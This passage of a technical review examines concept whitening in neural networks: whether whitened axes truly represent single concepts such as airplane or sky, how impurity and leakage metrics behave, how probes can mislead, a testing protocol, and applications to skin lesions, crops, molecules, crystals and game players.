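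A lower AUC can be a sign of a better axis, because an axis that ignores correlated concepts loses the predictive information they carry. Suppose a layer's airplane signal is half noise, while its sky signal is exact. In the photographs where airplane and sky have a correlation of 0.6, the best linear predictor of airplanes would give the sky signal a weight of 0.37, nearly as much as the 0.39 for the airplane signal. Its correlation with the airplane label would be 0.78. Using the airplane signal alone would lower this to 0.71, but a clear sky would no longer raise the score.

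This also limits what we can conclude about purity from the trade-off theorem. The unconstrained axis is the best linear predictor of its label, so in an early layer that hardly represents airplanes, the airplane axis would rely heavily on sky.

### Does an airplane axis capture sky?

Zhou and Gerych's criticism that an airplane axis in concept whitening also captures sky is partly right, but whitening already corrects for some of the co-occurrence. With one concept and plain averages, a picture's score on the axis is proportional to

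$$(\bar{z}_{\text{examples}} - \mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z - \mu),$$

where $\bar{z}_{\text{examples}}$ is the average activation of the examples before whitening. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ removes as much sky as the main dataset would lead one to expect in a picture of an airplane.

If a layer again holds both labels exactly, the weight the airplane axis gives to sky depends on how many of the example pictures contain sky. In the main dataset, 80% of the airplane photographs do. If 80% of the examples do too, the axis gives sky no weight. If all of them do, it gives sky and airplane equal weight. If only half do, the axis overcorrects and gives sky a weight of −0.6 for every 1 it gives to airplane, even though an even split might seem fairest.

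The examples in the original experiments were crops from a different collection, so there is no reason to expect the proportions to match. Zhou and Gerych are probably right that the airplane axis still partly represented sky, but they report no comparison with a concept whitening layer, and the size of the effect is unknown.

ConceptBasis may not solve this problem either. It controls only for concepts on its list, and the language model that labelled its pictures was told to judge the main object and ignore the background. The sky behind an airplane therefore has no label, and the regression can't correct for it. Unlike concept whitening, the method also needs a label for every concept on every picture.

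### Should a correlation be removed or represented?

Simon and colleagues, whose theorem allows factors to be correlated, point out that hair length and gender are clearly different concepts even though they are statistically dependent. The photograph example gives a practical reason to keep such a correlation. Suppose somebody raises the airplane axis by 1 and leaves the sky axis alone. In a layer that holds both labels exactly, the edit would change the two labels by these amounts:

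| Axes | Change in airplane | Change in sky |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 0 |
| Decorrelated | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Exclusive | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Only the unconstrained axes allow one concept to be changed without changing the other. The score on the exclusive airplane axis does not depend on sky, yet changing that axis adds the most sky. This is because the exclusive sky axis subtracts some airplane from its score, so when airplane goes up, sky must also go up to keep that score the same.

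Whitened axes also depend on the dataset that produced them. If the network is later given photographs in which airplanes and sky occur independently, the unconstrained axes become uncorrelated. The whitened axes, which still subtract the old correlation, have a correlation of −0.6.

Conditional independence may be a better requirement. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) considers data in which a third factor correlates two attributes, such as a person's activity and identity in recordings of movement. It requires the representations to be independent once the attribute is known, but not overall. The unconstrained axes pass this test, since the airplane axis is always 1 for airplanes, with or without sky. The decorrelated airplane axis fails because it still depends on the sky among airplanes.

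Networks trained without such constraints may represent correlations between concepts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that the arrangement of features for the months matches how often they are active together. Forcing those features onto uncorrelated axes would discard a pattern the network learned from the data.

Evidence about what a network uses still has to be corrected for correlations. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without an artificial lens mark, so the network could not have learned to rely on the mark. They then added it to some of the melanoma pictures used to examine the network. As the correlation between mark and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the mark. Their method estimates each concept's share of a layer's variance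 after accounting for all the other concepts and the diagnosis. It attributed less than 1% to the mark in the last two layers.

When two concepts share some variance, the method assigns the shared part to the stronger one. This convention prevents many false alarms, but it would understate the weaker concept if that were the one that mattered.

Without further assumptions, no method can separate concepts that always occur together. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a few exceptions make separation possible in theory. It tests this on generated sentences, controlling how often two properties, such as a positive tone and a scientific subject, occur together in the training data. Linear probes recovered the concepts equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. One method still worked well at a correlation of 1, but it learned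 from the differences between pairs of sentences in which some of the properties changed, which gave it information that the correlated examples alone did not provide.

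## How can an approximate match be verified?

No axis in a trained network matches a concept exactly, so anyone who relies on an axis to represent a concept has to measure the mismatch. Many scores do this, but they can give completely different results for the same layer.

### What the answer depends on

The airplane and sky labels in the earlier photographs have a correlation of 0.6. If a probe predicted sky from the airplane axis with an AUC of 0.85, that might or might not count against the axis.

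The correlation between the labels accounts for most of the result. In these photographs the airplane label alone predicts sky with an AUC of 0.80, so only the remaining 0.05 is evidence of extra information. However, a larger probe, or the same one trained on more examples, might reach 0.95. A probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the information is absent. The test is also limited to the concepts chosen for it. If the axis carries information about whether a photograph shows dusk, the test can't detect it without labels for dusk.

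Verifying an approximate match also requires choosing a tolerance. With 200 test photographs, half of them showing sky, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.05 could be due to chance. A real difference of that size would hardly matter to somebody who is only looking for suspicious pictures, but it could matter a great deal to a radiologist who wants to correct one concept without changing another.

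### Two scores from research on disentanglement

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures whether each concept has an axis to itself. For concept $c_j$, let $a_{(1)}$ and $a_{(2)}$ be the two axes that share the most information with its label. With $k$ concepts,

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{I(a_{(1)};c_j) - I(a_{(2)};c_j)}{H(c_j)},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the label. A score of 1 means that one axis determines each concept and no other axis reveals anything about it. MIG is therefore mainly a test of containment. It also penalises correlations that really exist in the data, because a perfect sky axis shares information with the airplane label and so narrows the gap.

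DCI disentanglement is closer to exclusivity. (The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.) A model learns to predict every concept from all the axes together, and $R_{ij}$ records how important axis $i$ was for concept $j$. Dividing by the axis's total importance gives proportions $P_{ij}$, and the axis scores

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}.$$

An axis's score is 1 if the axis matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The layer's score is an average of these scores, with more weight for the more important axes.

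### The oracle and niche impurity scores

The oracle impurity score (OIS), which *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* introduced in 2023, subtracts what the labels reveal about one another. It starts with a table $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the AUC of a probe that predicts concept $j$ from axis $i$ alone. A second table, $\pi(c, c)$, comes from giving the same kind of probe the true label of concept $i$ instead of the axis. The true labels are the "oracle". Then

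$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \rVert_F,$$

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units. It trains on 80% of the test data, and the other 20% supplies the AUC.

For example, suppose an airplane axis and a sky axis each detect their own concept perfectly. The sky axis predicts airplanes with an AUC of 0.80, as well as the sky label does, but the airplane axis predicts sky with an AUC of 0.90. The only difference between the tables is 0.10, so the OIS is 0.10.

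Information about a concept may also lie scattered over several axes, none of which reveals much alone. The niche impurity score (NIS) looks for this. The niche of concept $j$ contains every axis whose correlation with the concept's label exceeds a threshold $\beta$, ignoring the sign. A classifier then tries to predict the concept from the axes outside the niche, and its AUC is the niche impurity $\mathrm{NI}_j(\beta)$. The score averages this over concepts and thresholds:

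$$\mathrm{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{NI}_j(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

In practice, $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. An NIS of 0.5 means that the axes outside the niche contain no information about the concepts, and 1 means that every concept can be predicted perfectly from them.

Both definitions cover only the axes assigned to concepts, so a good NIS would not show containment in a concept whitening layer with hundreds of unassigned axes.

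### A layer with five secrets on every axis

The 2023 paper tested the scores on artificial axes with a known fault. It generated 3,000 examples of five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts. In the pure version, each axis had a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. The impure version divided each of these ranges into 16 narrow bands, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and drew the value from the matching band, so a precise reading of any single axis would reveal all five concepts.

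| Score | Pure axes | Impure axes |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| NIS (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| MIG (higher is better) | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

MIG and DCI wrongly rated a layer with five hidden copies of concepts on every axis as almost perfect, for different reasons. DCI's model can use all the axes at once, but it relies little on the hidden copies because a concept is easiest to predict from its own axis.

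MIG failed because of how the paper estimated mutual information. It sorted the axis values into 20 bins, each about 0.05 wide, while the bands were only 0.003 wide. All 16 bands of a range therefore fell into practically the same bin. Much finer bins and enough data would show that every axis determines every concept, and MIG would drop to 0. The paper suggests that its estimate of mutual information may be at fault, and recommends the AUC of a probe instead.

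But the probes missed much of the impurity too. With a correlation of 0.25 between the hidden variables behind the concepts, each label predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. A probe that could read the bands perfectly would raise this AUC to 1 and give an OIS of about 75%. The reported 22.6% corresponds to a typical AUC of only 0.71. On a set of simple images, the paper found that OIS hardly changed once the probe had at least 32 hidden units. This suggests that the probe was adequate for those images, but the artificial axes show that the same probe can miss much of the impurity in other cases.

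The pure axes should have had an OIS of 0, since they contain no information beyond their labels. They scored 4.7% because the formula squares the differences between the tables, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. A typical error of 0.026 in each AUC for another concept is enough to produce this score. The same axes had an NIS of 66.3% because NIS doesn't subtract anything for correlated labels, and here the other four labels together predict the fifth with an AUC of about 0.65.

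### How concept whitening scored

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* also compared concept whitening with eight other models, each trained five times with different random seeds. The data included two sets of synthetic images, dSprites (plain shapes in different positions) and 3dshapes (coloured objects in a room). Concept bottlenecks had the purest individual axes by OIS, while concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that used no concept labels. Its scores were worse when the probe received an axis's full map than when it received only the pooled value, which fits the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in maps of handwritten digits.

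This is the broadest evidence so far against the purity of concept whitening, but OIS can exaggerate the problem because it also counts missing information as impurity. Suppose that a layer's axes are noise and the five concepts are independent. The axes contain no information about other concepts, but the OIS is still 45%, twice that of the layer with five secrets, because they also fail to detect their own concepts. A high OIS could mean that concept whitening failed to align its axes in these small networks, as it often did for Mahinpei and colleagues. Reporting the diagonal of the first table separately would settle this, since it contains only the AUCs for each axis's own concept.

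One reason to expect poor detection on dSprites is that two of its five concepts are positions, such as whether the shape is in the left half of the picture. A convolutional axis responds to a pattern almost equally wherever it occurs, and pooling then discards the location. The bottlenecks in the comparison had fully connected layers before the concepts, so they could learn positions easily. The full maps have the opposite problem, because any map that shows the shape also shows where it is, and so reveals both position concepts. Position concepts can't explain the results on 3dshapes, where the concepts are colours, size, shape and viewing angle.

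Concept bottlenecks outperformed concept whitening whether the concepts were independent or strongly correlated, so correlated labels are unlikely to have caused the difference.

### Reading the right concept from the wrong place

An axis may have an excellent OIS and still respond to the wrong part of the photograph. If every photograph of an airplane showed sky and no other photograph did, an axis that responded only to sky would have an OIS of 0.

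Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* with pictures of two objects, each independently a triangle or a square. Concept bottlenecks with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly. They were also about equally pure as measured by OIS (0.05 to 0.10) and NIS (0.41 to 0.47). The researchers then searched for changes outside one object that would most alter the prediction for that object. These changes moved the predicted probability by at least 0.4 on average in every model, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer models.

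A deliberate search can find very unnatural pictures, and a milder test gave a much better result. For a seven-layer model with the worst possible score in the search, covering the object itself changed the prediction by 0.50, while covering something else changed it by only 0.05. On ordinary pictures, the model's predictions evidently depended mostly on the right object.

The results on photographs of birds are more worrying, because covering the relevant part of the bird changed the concept predictions only slightly more than covering an unrelated part (0.113 against 0.107 on average). The network could still predict the colour of a hidden tail, presumably from the rest of the bird. The difference was larger in everyday scenes with labelled objects (0.144 against 0.095). A simple way to run this test on an airplane axis would be to cover the airplane in some test photographs and the sky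 in others.

### Measuring leakage as information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, raise two other objections to OIS. They computed it for bottlenecks that pass on only yes-or-no concept values from a separately trained concept network, which rules out leakage by their definition. OIS was still well above zero, and about as high as in models with heavy leakage. It also varied so much between repeated evaluations of the same model that it usually could not be used to tell two models apart. Both problems are to be expected from a formula that adds up the squared errors of many small probes.

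NIS did worse, because it was high for every model and tended to be higher for models with less leakage. This also happened on data with independent concepts, so correlated labels can't be the whole reason. The thresholds may contribute. Suppose that each axis detects its concept perfectly and carries no other information, but has a correlation of only 0.8 with the label because its values are graded. At every threshold above 0.8, the axis falls outside its own niche, so the classifier can use it. The NIS is then 0.6 instead of 0.5, even though the layer has no impurity.

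Parisini and colleagues propose two scores based on mutual information. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of a concept is the extra information that its axis $\hat{c}_i$ carries about the network's final answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

The interconcept leakage (ICL) of two concepts is the extra information that their axes carry about each other:

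$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; S(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - S(c_i, c_j)\bigr), \qquad S(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

Both are averaged over the concepts, and both were close to zero for the bottlenecks without leakage.

The scores were validated against the accuracy each model lost when correct labels replaced all its concept values. On bird photographs, this loss had a correlation of 0.72 with CTL, 0.67 with ICL and 0.44 with OIS. On skin lesions, the correlations were 0.49, 0.41 and −0.06. CTL predicted the loss best on both datasets, but it has an advantage because both CTL and the loss concern the final answer. OIS measures the information an axis contains about other concepts, which may have little effect on the answer.

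ICL can miss misaligned axes in a whitened layer because it compares the axes with each other and not with the labels. Suppose two concepts depend on two independent, normally distributed values, and each concept is present when its value is positive. After a 45-degree rotation, the two axes are still independent, so their ICL is 0, but each axis detects both concepts equally well, with an AUC of 0.83. For models that represent each concept by several numbers, Parisini and colleagues measure how much information one concept's representation carries about another concept's label, which would reveal this fault.

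CTL examines one axis at a time, so it can miss leaks that matter only in combination. If one axis leaks one half of a code and another axis leaks the other half, neither may say anything about the answer alone. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by treating all the axes together:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

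Leakage is how much the axes reveal about the answer beyond what the true concepts already reveal. It can be estimated by training two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the axes. The estimate is the first classifier's average negative log-likelihood minus the second's.

In simulations where Makonnen and colleagues controlled the leakage, the estimate generally fell when the leakage did, but its size and stability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were below zero, although a true amount of information cannot be negative.

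CTL and this last measure count only information about the answer. If an airplane axis also revealed the colour of beds, and that colour was irrelevant to the task, neither measure would detect it. A high value isn't always a fault, since some leakage may be benign.

### A probe can succeed without the concept

All these scores measure agreement with the labels, but a probe can match the labels for the wrong reason. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes*, using a 50-layer residual network and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they trained a linear probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it misclassified as containing horses. Then they trained another probe to distinguish these 50 from ordinary pictures without horses, so none of its training pictures contained a horse.

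On average over the 148 objects, the probes trained without examples of the object detected it with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the normal directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur in the same rooms.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a normal probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object, such as pasture. Some of it probably does, but the misclassified pictures may also have shown cows or donkeys, which look like horses. The experiment doesn't distinguish errors caused by similar backgrounds from errors caused by similar shapes.

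In a more specific test, they cut each object out of its picture and placed it on a random background. The accuracy of normal probes fell from 83% to 55%, hardly better than guessing. Directions computed from the difference between two averages, which are the closest to the objective of concept whitening, fell from 80% to 54%. Probes trained to match the object's outline, with the same weights at every location, did best but reached only 61%. Pasted pictures look unnatural, which may lower the accuracy of any probe, so the probes probably rely on backgrounds less than these falls suggest.

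The axes that Chen and colleagues trained on cropped pictures might do better, but their AUCs don't test this, because the test pictures were crops of the same kind.

### Containment and disentanglement can disagree

Naowarat and colleagues, who found two different "gender parts" in BERT, give four measurements for any part of a layer. Retention and leakage measure containment. Retention is how well a probe inside the part predicts the concept, and leakage is how well a probe outside it does. Purity and interference measure disentanglement. Purity is how badly a probe inside the part predicts another concept, and interference is how badly a probe outside the part predicts it.

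One pair of measurements is a poor predictor of the other, because a part can be free of other concepts while a copy of its own concept remains elsewhere. The results can also depend on which concept one starts from. Removing the gender part of BERT did not make professions harder to predict. But Naowarat and colleagues also located professions with LEACE, a method that whitens the activations before finding a concept's directions, and removing that part did make gender harder to predict. The profession part covers 28 professions, so it has many more dimensions than the single direction for gender and more room for overlap.

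In speech as well, the conclusion depended on the method used to locate a concept. One study compared five methods on HuBERT, a model of spoken language, using speech sounds and speakers as the concepts. LEACE did best overall. Linear classifiers found parts of the representation that predicted the concepts very well, but a great deal of information about the concepts remained outside those parts. Even random directions retained a fair amount of information about speech sounds, so a good probe result on a chosen part means little unless it is compared with the result for a random part of the same size.

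LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can recover the concept outside its part, but only on the data used to find the part. When LEACE and the probes used data from the same 40 speakers, the part seemed to contain nearly all the speaker information. With 40 new speakers, a probe could again identify speakers from information outside the part. Using 1,172 speakers to find the part helped only a little when the part still had 40 dimensions. A larger part contained more of the speaker information, but also more information about speech sounds.

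A concept whitening axis is a single dimension fitted to one set of example pictures. Probes trained and tested on those same pictures could make the concept look better contained in that axis than it is.

### Tests by intervention

Testing whether a network uses an axis requires changing the axis's value, which a probe cannot do. In a concept bottleneck, the natural change is to replace a predicted concept with its correct value. If the later layers use the axis to represent the same concept that people associate with it, this correction should improve the network's final prediction.

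Parisini and colleagues describe two bottleneck models trained on 3dshapes that differed only in how strongly training rewarded correct concepts. Both predicted the concepts and the answers perfectly. When every concept was set to its correct value, one model still made no errors, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Its later layers had learned to use small differences between the concept values, and the corrections erased them.

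Similar corrections on dSprites helped a bottleneck whose concept values were probabilities and harmed one whose values were unbounded. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* reports that the harmed model also had the higher OIS and NIS. An unbounded value has no obvious setting for "present" or "absent", so the experiment used the 95th and 5th percentiles of each axis's values. The same percentiles would work for concept whitening.

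Parisini and colleagues argue that a bad response to corrections always indicates leakage, but that a good response doesn't rule it out. The second claim is certainly right, as concept embedding models show. These models represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and are given correct concepts during training. The network computes new vectors for every picture, so the correct vector can also carry information about the answer. Such models can respond very well to corrections while leaking heavily.

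The first point is less certain for concept whitening. Setting one axis to its 95th percentile while leaving the other 511 unchanged may, like shuffling, produce a combination of values that no picture would, which may make the output worse.

A direction can easily pass a loose test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took small steps along directions for "dog" in a network that can classify 117 breeds. The steps raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with around 50% for most other classes. All the methods of fitting a direction gave similar results on this test, although their results differed considerably when the backgrounds changed. The network uses information about dogs along these directions, but the test can't show that the directions represent only dogs.

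### A short protocol

The following procedure tests the four senses of correspondence separately:

1. Divide the labelled pictures into three sets, to align the axes, train the probes and test them. Include pictures that separate correlated concepts, such as airplanes in hangars and empty skies.
2. Choose the tolerance before seeing any results, according to what the axis is for.
3. Give each probe exactly what the next layer receives. If that is a full map, a pooled value is not enough.
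4. Run the tests in the table, and report each result separately.

| Sense | Test | Result to look for | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUC against each other concept in turn, also with new backgrounds | High even in the worst case | Best axis after a random rotation |
| Exclusivity | Probes of increasing size on the axis alone, for every other labelled concept | No better than the concept's own label | Shuffled labels |
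| Containment | Probes on all the other axes, including the unassigned ones | No better than the labels of the other concepts | Shuffled labels, and a probe on the whole layer |
| Use | Set the axis to typical values for "present" and "absent" | Output changes as it does between real pictures with and without the concept | Equally large steps in random directions |

The original experiments lacked a random-rotation control, which removes only the alignment. The search for the best rotated axis and the final test should use different pictures, because the best of 512 axes will look good partly by luck.

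To test against shuffled labels, one randomly reassigns each concept's labels among the pictures, retrains the same probe, and repeats this many times. The AUC on new pictures should be about 0.5, and its spread across repeats shows how large a difference chance can produce. Accuracy on the training pictures cannot verify a match. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their linear probes perfectly separated the training examples of all 148 objects, because the layer had far more dimensions than there were examples.

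A failed probe on the other axes is evidence of containment only if the probe on the whole layer can read the concept. All of these tests need repeating over several training runs, since runs can differ as much as they did with the handwritten digits.

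## Has the method worked on other data and architectures?

Since 2020, researchers have tried concept whitening on images of crops and skin lesions, and on data about molecules, crystals and people's movements in a video game. The networks mostly did their tasks about as well as they did without it. But these studies provide less evidence than the original experiments that the axes match their concepts, and none tested whether an aligned axis also carries other concepts.

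### Related concepts

Ordinary concept whitening has no way to take into account that Melrose and Fuji are both kinds of apple. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, gave the method a tree of concepts. They used 9,173 pictures of crops and weeds in 21 classes, and every class was also a concept. Their objective rewards an axis for responding to its parent concept as well as to its own:

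$$\max_{Q} \; \sum_i \Bigl( q_i^T m_i + \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{c} q_c^T m_i \Bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^TQ = I.$$

Here $m_i$ is the average whitened activation of concept $i$, and $c$ runs over its $N_i$ children. With three kinds of apple, the target for the Melrose axis is the Melrose average plus a third of the apple average.

In the original method, the concept examples directly change only the rotation. Dai and colleagues also addressed this limitation, by adding a loss that trains the rest of the network. The loss pushes pictures of sibling concepts, such as Melrose and Fuji, at least a set distance apart, but keeps them closer to each other than to pictures of "cousins", concepts whose parents are siblings.

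The new loss may even be responsible for the whole effect. The published pseudocode computes the extra term in the rotation from the child's pictures, whereas the formula uses the parent's. If the actual code follows the pseudocode, the term only rescales the child's gradient, and nothing in the rotation links the Melrose axis to apples in general.

The evidence about the axes is a two-dimensional map of the layer. On this map, the three kinds of apple were scattered among the other fruit with ordinary concept whitening but close together with the new method, whose loss trains the network to group them this way. Like the original similarity scores, the map does not depend on how the axes are rotated.

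The new method puts more relevant pictures at the top of each axis than ordinary concept whitening does. In layer 4, the top five pictures on the Melrose axis were all weeds under ordinary concept whitening, while the new method already matched concepts better. Ordinary concept whitening took until layer 8 to do so. This comparison covers five pictures for each of six concepts, and Dai and colleagues report no AUC for any axis.

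Their method also keeps the axes perpendicular, so the axes still can't match related concepts exactly. Suppose 15% of the pictures show apples, divided equally among three kinds, and a layer encodes "apple" and the three kinds exactly. The best uncorrelated axes would then have a correlation of 0.90 with each kind, but only 0.73 with "apple".

In ordinary concept whitening, blue wings, blue napes and blue tails all compete in a single rotation. Barton and colleagues' 2026 extension groups the axes by body part, so each concept competes mostly with other concepts about the same part.

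### Several concepts in one picture

Medical pictures rarely come with the boxes that Chen and colleagues used for cropping, and one skin lesion may show several concepts at once. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024), in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, replaced the boxes with masks that they computed from picture-level labels:

1. Train a separate network to predict which concepts each picture shows.
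2. For each concept, multiply that network's feature map by the concept's classifier weights at every location, which gives a map of where the evidence lies.
3. Scale the map to between 0 and 1, and keep only the locations above 0.5.
4. Average the whitened activations at those locations, and use this average to align the concept's axis.

They tested this on two image collections, Derm7pt (827 images, 12 concepts) and SkinCon (3,230 images, 22 concepts). The axes detected their concepts with an average AUC of 0.774 on Derm7pt and 0.781 on SkinCon, better than ordinary concept whitening, the best single filters or fitted concept vectors. The scores are useful but modest, well below the 0.9 or more that Chen and colleagues reported for objects in a deep layer.

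A further experiment on Derm7pt raises doubts about why the masks help. The average AUC was 0.748 with whole pictures and 0.759 with random masks. Random masks therefore gave over 40% of the improvement from concept masks, without any information about where the concepts were. Hou and colleagues suggest that random masks act like a known training technique that makes a network more robust by hiding parts of pictures.

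The differences are also small for the size of the test set. The Derm7pt test set had about 124 pictures, so a diagnosis AUC near 0.88 has a standard error of three or four percentage points. One conference reviewer questioned whether the gains were significant. In their published reply, Hou and colleagues said they had averaged three runs, as earlier work did, and promised more statistical analysis.

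The masks address the known problem of concepts that appear together, but their quality is limited by the network that produced them. If that network recognises irregular streaks partly by the surrounding colour, the mask may include that colour too.

Another reviewer objected that clinical concepts are related, but the method forces their axes to be perpendicular. The 12 concepts in Derm7pt include opposites, such as regular and irregular streaks. Hou and colleagues replied that they wanted an exact one-to-one match between axes and concepts, and that they planned to try a nearly orthogonal matrix.

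They went beyond detection and measured how much each axis mattered to the diagnosis by shuffling its values among the pictures, as Chen and colleagues had done. The concepts whose axes mattered most for melanoma and for harmless moles agreed with dermatologists' findings. This is reasonable evidence that the diagnosis depends on those axes, though they may also carry other information.

### Molecules

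Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, applied the method to graph networks. These networks treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and compute a vector for each atom from the atom and its neighbours. Whitening and rotation carry over easily because each atom can be treated like a location in an image.

But max-pooling requires a grid, so they designed a substitute that keeps the atoms scoring highest along a learned direction and averages them. They replaced all three normalisation layers of each network, whereas Chen and colleagues had replaced one.

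The concepts were defined by thresholds on chemical properties, such as "fewer than six heteroatoms" (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen). Proietti and colleagues do not report how well any axis detects its concept. They report the original paper's similarity ratio, but it cannot show alignment.

Their most direct evidence comes from GNNExplainer, a program that looks for the atoms that most influence a chosen value. In the examples they show, the atoms that most influenced the heteroatom axis were mostly heteroatoms, usually oxygen and nitrogen. This is a sensible check that the axis responds to the right part of the molecule, and most work on concept whitening lacks such a check.

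However, the axis was trained on molecules with *few* heteroatoms, so its value should fall as heteroatoms are added. Highlighting the influential atoms does not show whether they raise or lower the value, which an AUC would have settled.

To measure how much a network uses each axis, Proietti and colleagues calculated how strongly the output responds to small changes along it. In the last layer of a network that predicts whether a drug can enter the brain, the axis for general drug-likeness mattered most, followed by those for heteroatoms and for nitrogen and oxygen atoms. Earlier research had also found these three properties useful for the task. The last two overlap heavily, since every nitrogen or oxygen atom is a heteroatom, so it is hard to tell from their similar scores how much each one matters separately.

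They also measured how far a prediction drops after removing the atoms that GNNExplainer marks as important. For brain entry, the drop was 0.31 with concept whitening and 0.24 without, but the standard deviations were about 0.4. This measure also evaluates explanations of the final prediction, so it would not reveal a mislabelled axis.

### Crystals

*Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, from December 2025, is the most recent paper to apply the method to a new kind of data. Delafossites are layered crystals made of two metals and an element such as oxygen or sulphur. One network classified 33,520 simulated crystals by how their layers were stacked, using three angles between atoms as its concepts. Another predicted whether a crystal was non-magnetic, ferromagnetic or antiferromagnetic, using nine concepts that described the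 crystal's electrons and magnetic interactions.

The paper measures how well a latent dimension matches a concept using $R^2$, the share of the concept's variation that the dimension accounts for. In the magnetic network, $R^2$ was about 0.6 for the number of electrons in each metal's d shell and 0.4 to 0.5 for the best of the magnetic interactions. But the paper describes the measure as how strongly *any* dimension correlates with the concept, so a concept could score well on an axis assigned to another concept or to none.

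An $R^2$ of 0.6 is also unimpressive for the d electrons, because the network receives each atom's number of d electrons as an input. The paper notes signs of overfitting for these concepts and says the network did not map them properly onto the atoms. It describes the alignment of the magnetic interactions as more stable, despite their lower scores.

### People's intentions

In 2021, Oguntola and colleagues tried the method on the behaviour of Minecraft players. They used recordings of 75 rescue missions in the game to train a network that predicts which victim or doorway a player will go to next. Ten concepts covered the time elapsed, what the player could see, and what the player had been told beforehand.

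The network's input is a grid showing what the player probably believes about the building. It doesn't include the elapsed time or the player's instructions, so an axis for "over eight minutes elapsed" has to rely on indirect signs, perhaps how much of the building the player has explored, much as the early airplane axis relied on colours.

Oguntola and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict, from the ten axis values alone, whether the network would choose a critical victim, another victim or an opening. The tree was right 93% of the time. They take this as a sign of good concept activations, but they did not measure how well each axis detected its concept. Leakage would produce the same result, because an axis that also encodes the network's choice makes that choice easier to predict. Training the same kind of tree on the ten true concept labels would have shown how much of the 93%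 the concepts themselves can explain.

### Did task performance hold?

The table compares each network that uses concept whitening with an ordinary version. All figures are percentages. The molecule results are for a graph network with attention, and their ranges cover five ways of reducing an axis to one number per molecule.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary network | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
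| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | AUC | 89.5 | 86.5, or 88.6 with masks |
| Skin lesions (SkinCon) | AUC | 80.9 | 79.5, or 80.5 with masks |
| Drugs entering the brain | AUC | 89 | 89 to 97 |
| Blocking an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's | AUC | 86 | 91 to 94 |
| Failure in trials for toxicity | AUC | 84 | 88 to 90 |
| Blocking HIV | AUC | 80 | 74 to 80 |
| Stacking of crystals | Accuracy | 85.6 | 84.9 |
| Player's next destination | Accuracy | 73.0 | 84.0 |

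The crops are missing because Dai and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary concept whitening. With a 50-layer residual network, their full method reached 69.5% accuracy, against about 69.2% for ordinary concept whitening, but the reported spread between runs was over three points.

On the toxicity task, Proietti and colleagues also tried eight concepts one at a time, and each raised the AUC from the ordinary network's 0.86 to between 0.91 and 0.95. If the choice of concept hardly matters, the improvement probably comes from the whitening or from the extra training, which lasted up to 50 epochs. They instead attribute their gains to the concepts, which they think make the atoms' vectors more informative. They trained no network with whitening alone, a control that was also missing from the original experiments.

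The type of normalisation mattered. When the ordinary network normalised each molecule separately, its AUC for predicting whether a molecule enters the brain was only 0.60. Replacing those normalisation layers with concept whitening raised the AUC to between 0.87 and 0.92.

The Minecraft results are harder to explain. With all ten concepts, concept whitening raised accuracy by 11 points. Accuracy was 69.2% without the three concepts about the player's instructions, and 41.2% with only the three about what the player could see. Starting from the weights of a trained ordinary network raised the 41.2% only to 54.9%.

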